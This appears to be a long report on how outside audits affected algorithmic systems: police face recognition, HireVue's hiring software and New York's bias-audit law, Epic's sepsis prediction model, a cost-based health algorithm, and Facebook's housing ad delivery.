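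Some police forces have responded more fully to doubts about accuracy. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias problems in live face recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people, and stopped using it before the regulator's own audit. The ICO later made 107 recommendations to five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Accepting a recommendation only commits a force to change, and the council's reversal shows that police can also undo changes they have already made.

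The government's November 2026 plans would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a police force using the technology. The testing requirement alone would not have prevented the reversal, because police chiefs already had the laboratory's findings when they made it. The watchdog might have, if it had learned of the decision in time and if the planned code of practice had given it a standard to enforce.

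## Hiring software: a dropped video feature and New York City's compulsory bias audits

IBM and Microsoft did not ask for the Gender Shades audit, but in hiring, the company that makes or uses the software usually picks the auditor and pays for the audit. HireVue, an American company that sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis and that an auditor had cleared its assessments on fairness. HireVue says it decided to drop the feature before the audit began. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, but few employers have published one, and an employer may keep using a tool no matter how bad its result is.

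### How HireVue came to drop facial analysis

Candidates in a HireVue interview answer set questions on webcam, and software scores the recording. In some of the company's older models, facial movements could count towards the score.

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaigning group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. EPIC's *In re HireVue* alleges that the company falsely denied using facial recognition and judged applicants with a secret algorithm that fell short of international standards for AI.

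In its press release, HireVue (2021) says it removed visual analysis from all new assessments "early in 2020". Its stated reason was that software had become so much better at analysing what candidates said that visual analysis added little. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog, adds that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than the other parts of the assessment did.

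O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy hired by HireVue, carried out its audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), dated 15 December, records that the phase-out of visual features "began before audit" but was unfinished, because HireVue was removing the features from existing models only as each came up for its annual review. On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced the audit and the end of visual analysis together. Kahn (2021) linked the two in the headline *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*.

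So the audit's findings cannot have caused the decision. The timing comes from HireVue, and ORCAA accepted the company's assurances about the status of each change, but HireVue was advertising the audit and had no obvious reason to understate its role in a popular decision. The audit may have helped to keep the phase-out going. People ORCAA interviewed were concerned that the feature made candidates uncomfortable, and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to a human reviewer more often than others.

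EPIC's complaint fits the dates better, because it came shortly before the decision. EPIC (2021) also notes that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry when it announced the change. HireVue's technical explanation may be true as well, since a feature is easier to give up if it adds little accuracy and also attracts a federal complaint.

### What HireVue's auditor examined

ORCAA audited one use of the software, ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career candidates. These combine video answers and games into scores for eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates go on to an in-person interview, the software rejects the lowest-ranked, and a human reviews the rest. The audit left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales.

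HireVue called this "a representative use case" in its press release. ORCAA cautioned in its report that the use case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business, and said it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one.

The audit's test of accuracy was also narrower than an employer might assume. ORCAA checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers did better at the job. For the rest of the audit, ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups speaking for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then read documents and agreed a list of tasks with the company.

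HireVue made some changes after the audit. Its software had been setting aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue now lets the algorithm score those answers, which closed the gap in how often candidates were sent to a human reviewer. The change may not have helped those candidates, since a human might have been more lenient with someone who froze. HireVue also rewrote its instructions and made its scoring less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, such as "soda" or "pop". ORCAA did not independently check any of these changes.

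The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) uses HireVue as its example in discussing whether such audits reduce bias or are simply good public relations. ORCAA's report is fairly candid about its limits, but HireVue chose the auditor, had a say in what it examined, and quoted the most flattering sentence in its press release. An auditor who wants more work from such clients has a reason to go easy on them. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India has measured this problem.

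### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Both ORCAA's audit and New York's law rely on the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that a tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 24% ÷ 40% = 0.60. For tools that give scores, auditors compare scoring rates in the same way.

American employers usually read the ratio against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal anti-discrimination guidelines. A ratio below 0.8 raises a presumption that the process may be discriminating and deserves investigation. In the example, the tool would have to select 32 women to reach it. The rule settles nothing by itself, and a few invented results show why:

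| Selected from each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 and 24 of 100 | 40% and 24% | 0.60 | Whether the two groups were equally qualified |
| 10 of 25 and 6 of 25 | 40% and 24% | 0.60 | With so few people, the gap could easily be chance |
| 4,000 of 10,000 and 3,300 of 10,000 | 40% and 33% | 0.83 | The tool passes, though chance cannot explain a gap of 700 people |
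| 90 of 100 and 75 of 100 | 90% and 75% | 0.83 | The tool passes, though it rejects the second group 2.5 times as often |

HireVue told ORCAA that it guarded against the sampling problem by adding a test of statistical significance and looking for at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It also had a rule against releasing any assessment that showed a disparity that was both large and statistically significant.

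The ratio can be calculated without knowing who would have done the job well, whereas the error rates in the face recognition audits required knowing the correct answers. That makes the ratio easier to calculate, but it also means that a tool choosing people at random would score close to a perfect 1.

Pooling different jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white and 20 of 100 Black applicants for engineering jobs, and 20 of 100 white and 45 of 100 Black applicants for clerical ones. The tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin for each job, favoring white applicants in engineering and Black applicants in clerical work. When the jobs are combined, the selection rates are 35% and 32.5%, and the ratio of 0.93 passes. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools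 can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. After two rounds of rule-making and two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

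New York City's law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and post a summary of the audit results on their website, including impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined. An auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer still selects the auditor. Illinois has since placed an annual audit duty, in another form, on frontier developers.

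These duties fall on employers, even though most rent the software, because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the product's inner workings. Cen and Alur observe that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some vendors have arranged audits themselves. HireVue (2023) announced that it had hired a second firm, DCI Consulting Group, to audit its algorithms against the city's proposed rules.

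Candidates gain less than the notices might suggest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. Under Wright and colleagues' narrower reading, an employer need not offer an alternative unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, though a candidate can always decline to apply.

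Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the minimum at $500, while Gibson Dunn (2023) cites a city schedule that starts at $375. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so an employer can't easily work out how much it might owe.

None of these penalties depends on the audit's result. The law bans the use of a tool without a recent audit, a published summary and the required notices. An employer that meets all three requirements has complied, whether the lowest ratio is 0.95 or 0.20. The city's complaints page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing audit, summary or notice as problems to report, but not a low ratio. On paper, HireVue's own release rule was stricter than the law. Other discrimination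 laws still apply, though, and they give an employer with a low ratio a reason not to disclose it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search employers' websites and job listings for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as a determined applicant might.

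| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, a broader count was also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen published audits linked to the law in the law's first six months.

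Under the city's rules, software counts as a decision tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, including a human's. The employer decides whether any of these is true, so the evidence does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

Whether New York City's law requires an employer to publish an audit depends on how the employer uses its software. If two companies rent the same ranking software, one that interviews whoever comes top must publish an audit, but one whose managers treat the ranking as one of several equally weighted factors is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is exempt, uses no such software, has never heard of the law, or has paid for an audit and hidden it. Because of this ambiguity, which Wright and colleagues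 call "null compliance", outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The same discretion makes the results that employers did publish hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the threshold for a large disparity under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, break that rule. Their estimate needs some caution, because auditors have a commercial interest in finding problems. Several also said that their own clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it.

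Employers had also left out a fifth of the ratios, using a rule that lets them exclude groups making up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing figures concerned indigenous people. The rule has a sound statistical motive, as the table of invented results suggests, but it means that the groups who appear least in employers' data can go unaudited. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff of an audit firm, also lists demographic coverage and the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

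### Why an employer might hide an audit or drop the tool

An employer who publishes an impact ratio of 0.60 complies with the city's law but also gives evidence for a discrimination claim to any rejected applicant and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. No federal rule protects employers who publish in good faith. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients to risk the city's penalty rather than publish.

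That advice depends on the odds of getting caught as much as on the sums involved. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A year of New York's top penalty for a single violation would come to more than that. Other lawsuits could cost far more, but employers must also expect the city not to collect its penalty if they are to see it as the smaller risk.

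Neither Wright and colleagues nor the accounts of a later state audit name a tool that anyone withdrew because of a published ratio, but two cases come close. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. The audit requirement changed that deployment decision without any audit result. The other employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic categories, then took it down before the study began. It may have stopped using the tool or only hidden the report, and it did not reply when the researchers asked.

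Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers stop and ask whether they need the software. It is hard to know whether applicants benefit, because the human screeners who replace the software may be more or less biased than it was, and no law requires them to publish an impact ratio.

### The state audits the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that judged the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The most detailed accounts come from the law firm DLA Piper and from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, the firm that HireVue hired in 2023. Both firms profit when employers expect stricter enforcement, but they agree on the main findings.

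The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software, 75% of their calls never got through to the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Few applicants probably have much to report anyway, because they seldom know that software has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it.

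The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the department's check of their paperwork missed employers that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to go looking for violations. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

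The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audits and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

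A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over within weeks of that reply. He had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that received EPIC's complaint about HireVue. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's AI strategy is to enforce the city's existing laws. His early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions. To change much in hiring, his staff would have to question employers who have published nothing, and the department had just declined to set up that kind of search.

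## Hospital algorithms: tests by outside researchers and the vendors' revisions

Hospitals usually learn whether a patient fell ill, so researchers with access to their records can check software that predicts illness. In 2021 a test at the University of Michigan found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Epic, the vendor, released a better version in 2022, but says it began work on that version before the test was published. Three years after the release, more customers were using the old version than the new one.

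### The Michigan test

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records, has a sepsis model that runs inside its record software. The model updates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold set by the hospital. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review the tool before hospitals used it, and no formal system monitored how it performed across hospitals.

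Researchers at the University of Michigan's medical school compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 admissions to the university's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The researchers worked for a customer, so they fall slightly outside the usual definition of a third party, but they were independent of Epic. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the main results, measured at the alert threshold the hospital had adopted:

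| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUROC) | The chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect | 0.63, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | The share of sepsis patients the model flagged | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Specificity | The share of patients without sepsis for whom it raised no alert | 83% |
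| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% (843 of 6,971) |
| Alert burden | The share of all admissions that produced an alert | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |

Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they would already have known about many of those cases. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who were treated late and never flagged. The model could therefore have helped with roughly a fifth of the patients who were treated late, and it flagged 38 patients for each one it could have helped.

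### Epic's objections

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. In the statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also counted the 183 patients as a success, since doctors might otherwise have missed them. However, the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures.

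The dispute over how to define sepsis has more substance. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under the company's definition. But he objected, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had built a tool to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

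Antibiotic orders were among the sepsis model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals want the warning before a doctor suspects one. A later Michigan study tested the model using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model's accuracy was then no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

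Epic also denied being secretive, because hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could read the accuracy figures. But the model's accuracy at Michigan fell short of some of those figures.

### What Epic changed

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in the second half of 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on company documents, reports that, with this version, Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

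These changes closely match the criticisms, but *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic said it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. If that date is right, the study did not start the project, though it could still have influenced the remaining year or more of development. Customers may also have complained to Epic before anyone published. Epic described the release as an ordinary improvement and credited no outside finding, so the release would not count as a documented response on the Belfer Center's measure.

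### Independent tests of version 2

An early test of version 2, in one hospital's emergency department in 2025, gave an AUROC of 0.90. Three broader tests followed in 2026, each covering several hospitals and including inpatients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports on the model in live use at four health systems, including Michigan's. Two other groups ran the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the silent test at Mass General Brigham, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the one at Tufts Medicine.

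| Test | Hospital visits | Trained on local data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

These AUROCs can't be fairly compared with the 0.63 from 2021, because the definition of sepsis had changed. The four-system study allows a better comparison because it also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2's was higher at every site. At Michigan, version 2 raised false alarms for about 17% of patients, the same share as version 1 in 2021, but it detected 60% of the sepsis cases it was tested on instead of 33%.

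The new model also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC did not drop when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic or culture order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff.

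Some sepsis patients get no useful prediction from version 2. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the four-system study excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so if the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total.

The figures in the table also treat each hospital stay as a single prediction, whereas staff have to respond to alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute the software for some hours after an alert to spare their staff. In the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because muting after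 early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. The locally trained models in the four-system study did better on a similar measure, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, but staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

None of the three tests measured whether version 2 saves lives. For version 1, one hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that result prone to bias, because the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes and may have started recording milder cases.

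### Hospitals that kept the old version

Michigan switched off the model in April 2020, while its vendor was still selling it, after nurses reported too many alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. This was more than a year before Michigan's researchers published their test. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the nurses' experience was common. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of patients fell by 35% within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. This was partly because patients were sicker on average after hospitals cancelled routine surgery.

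Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used version 1 until it installed version 2 in November 2024, more than three years after publishing the most detailed evidence against version 1. The other three health systems in the 2026 study also used version 1 to alert staff until they installed version 2. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

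Other organizations were also slow to switch to version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organizations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 were still on version 1. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 in two county emergency departments in 2023, after version 2 had come out. Version 1 caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and in the median case its alert came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

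STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned version 1 off because it produced so many alerts, though the article's opening doesn't say how many hospitals did so. To switch to version 2, a hospital needs staff who can train the model on local records and choose a threshold. In the four-system study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

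### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more contact with nurses. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of one widely used algorithm that does this. The algorithm ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black Americans tend to spend less on health care than equally sick white Americans, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Pew Charitable Trusts attributes the difference in spending to unequal access.

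An invented example shows how this can happen even when every prediction is accurate. Two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and her care will cost $9,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, and his care will cost $6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will include the first patient and leave out the second. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would find no errors. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they compared the scores with patients' health.

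The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the bias. The company and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The audit's influence is easier to see here than in Epic's case, because the manufacturer developed the correction with the auditors. However, the 84% reduction came from an experiment and does not show which version hospitals went on to use.

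### Why researchers could run these tests

Both studies used patient records that the vendor did not control. A hospital's database holds the software's scores alongside test results, treatments and deaths, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes without the vendor's help or code. The Gender Shades auditors, by contrast, first had to build a labelled set of photographs. Researchers tested version 2 of the sepsis model the same way as version 1, by recording its scores and waiting for patients' outcomes. They could do this even though version 2 is more complex and some experts had warned in 2021 that complex models might be too hard for outsiders to check.

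Hospital records are an imperfect measure of who had sepsis, though. The four-system study counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out cases that doctors never treated. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions the researchers applied. A vendor and an auditor can therefore report quite different figures in good faith.

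Privacy rules also keep most outsiders from seeing the patient records needed for this work, so the auditors are mostly researchers at large teaching hospitals. Their results may not apply to a small rural hospital, which is less likely to have anyone who can repeat the test.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from the federal office that oversees health information technology (ASTP/ONC), found that 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had tested at least some of their models locally for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% and 57% had tested all or most of them. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and the figures don't show how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result led any hospital to drop a model. Research from the University of Minnesota found that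 hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, while others bought them off the shelf.

UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, has published the results of its model reviews. It requires every clinical model, including those from outside vendors, to pass a test on its own patients' data. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) report ten deployments, one model rejected before use because it performed poorly, and two retired for other reasons. One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department and was no longer needed after the hospital hired more staff. The review committee admits that it may not hear about algorithms embedded in a larger product, which is how Epic supplies its sepsis model.

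Testing clearly changed the deployment decision for the rejected model. Rejecting a model is easier before deployment, because staff have not yet come to rely on it. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 silently for the same reason, before considering whether to use it.

### Disclosure rules for prediction tools

A hospital that can't test an algorithm itself depends on what the vendor tells it. In January 2024, ONC issued a rule that set new requirements for "decision support interventions" in certified health record software (ONC, 2024). Developers who supply a predictive tool as part of that software must give detailed information about it, which the agency calls an AI "model card" (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Model cards inform the people who use the software, unlike hospital report cards, which let the public compare hospitals.

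The agency now wants to drop the requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, published on 29 December 2025, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The deletions include the model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the model card requirement would end on the day the agency publishes a final rule. Public comments closed on 27 February 2026, and in late August the agency still listed HTI-5 as a proposal, so the 2024 requirement remained in force.

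Model cards would probably not have exposed the problem with version 1, because Epic's customers already had its accuracy figures, which were too optimistic for Michigan. The cards can still help a hospital see whether a vendor tested its tool on similar patients and what the vendor counted as a case. The cost algorithm's fault was in that kind of detail. Without the requirement, a small hospital would have to get this information through its contract with a vendor that already runs its records system.

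## Housing advertisements on Facebook: audits followed by lawsuits

Outsiders have no record of which Facebook users saw which advertisement, so auditors bought advertisements themselves. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, showed that a landlord could hide a housing ad from Black users. In 2019 academics showed that Facebook's software skewed the audience by race even when the advertiser excluded nobody. Facebook made promises to the journalists that it failed to keep. It made lasting changes after civil rights groups, and then the federal government, took legal action.

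### Discriminatory ads that Facebook approved

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing advertisements. In October 2016 ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters and used Facebook's menu to exclude users whose activity Facebook had interpreted as showing an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad. Within weeks it promised to stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, jobs and credit, and in February 2017 it announced software to detect such ads. ProPublica (2017) reports that its article about the ad prompted this initiative, and that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began examining Facebook's practices after the article appeared.

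ProPublica repeated the test in November 2017. It bought dozens of rental ads that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps, and Facebook approved them, nearly all within minutes. The company admitted an enforcement failure and temporarily removed the option to exclude ethnic groups. A single approval was enough to show that the promised safeguard had failed, so ProPublica did not need statistics for the retest.

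The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued Facebook in March 2018. HUD filed an administrative complaint on 13 August, and about a week later Facebook removed more than 5,000 targeting options. In March 2019 the company settled with the Alliance and other groups. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code, and to block other options related to protected groups. It also agreed to identify housing ads before publication and to put active ones in a library that anyone could search.

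### The 2019 experiment on ad delivery

The settlement dealt mainly with targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. Delivery is the next stage, in which Facebook chooses which of those people see it. Each time there is space to show a user an ad, Facebook runs an automatic auction that weighs the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how the user will respond. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether delivery alone could skew an audience in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent just over $8,500 as ordinary advertisers, with no access to Facebook's internal data.

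The researchers mainly ran several ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content. All the ads then faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people they reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, to build a target list containing only white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and only Black voters from another, including Charlotte. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, that person was probably white. The researchers could not infer race for the roughly one-tenth of deliveries that fell outside the chosen regions.

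The job ads covered eleven occupations, with five pictures for each. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi ads was 75% Black.

For housing, the researchers varied whether a home was for rent or sale and whether it seemed cheap or luxurious. They ran each ad twice, swapping the regions of the Black and white voters the second time, so that regional differences in housing preferences would not be mistaken for racial ones. The audience for luxury rental ads was an estimated 27% white, compared with 49% for ads for cheap houses to buy. The housing ads showed little skew by sex. Black and white voters on the list may use Facebook at different rates, which could explain an uneven split in any one ad, but not why two ads targeted at the same list reached such different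 audiences.

Two further experiments help to explain the skew. The first varied only the budget. Audiences were over 55% male for ads with very low budgets and under 45% male for ads with high budgets. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so an ad with a low budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

In the second test, the researchers used pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The "male" pictures still reached more men than the "female" ones did. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would respond.

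Ali and colleagues could draw conclusions only about their own ads and could not tell which details of a housing ad caused the skew. Their paper still gave the government public evidence on a point Facebook disputed. HUD had formally charged the company with discrimination on 28 March 2019, and the company had replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system played a part. The paper appeared on 3 April, so it cannot have caused the charge.

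### The federal settlement

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose to have a federal court decide HUD's charge. That choice normally gives the Justice Department 30 days to sue, but the two sides extended the deadline so they could negotiate. The department filed its complaint, together with a settlement, on 21 June 2022, more than three years after the charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which handled the case, called it the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

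Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a fine of $115,054, the legal maximum but trivial for the company. The threat of a trial gave the government more leverage than the fine. If the two sides could not agree by the end of 2022 on how far Meta would reduce the skew, the settlement would lapse and the case would go to court. The department could not keep Meta's product off the market in the meantime, unlike the American regulators who withheld certification from Volkswagen's diesel cars.

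Meta also had to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads. The tool found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had introduced it after the 2019 settlement to replace an earlier version that raised discrimination concerns, but outside researchers tested it and found that it still produced biased audiences.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

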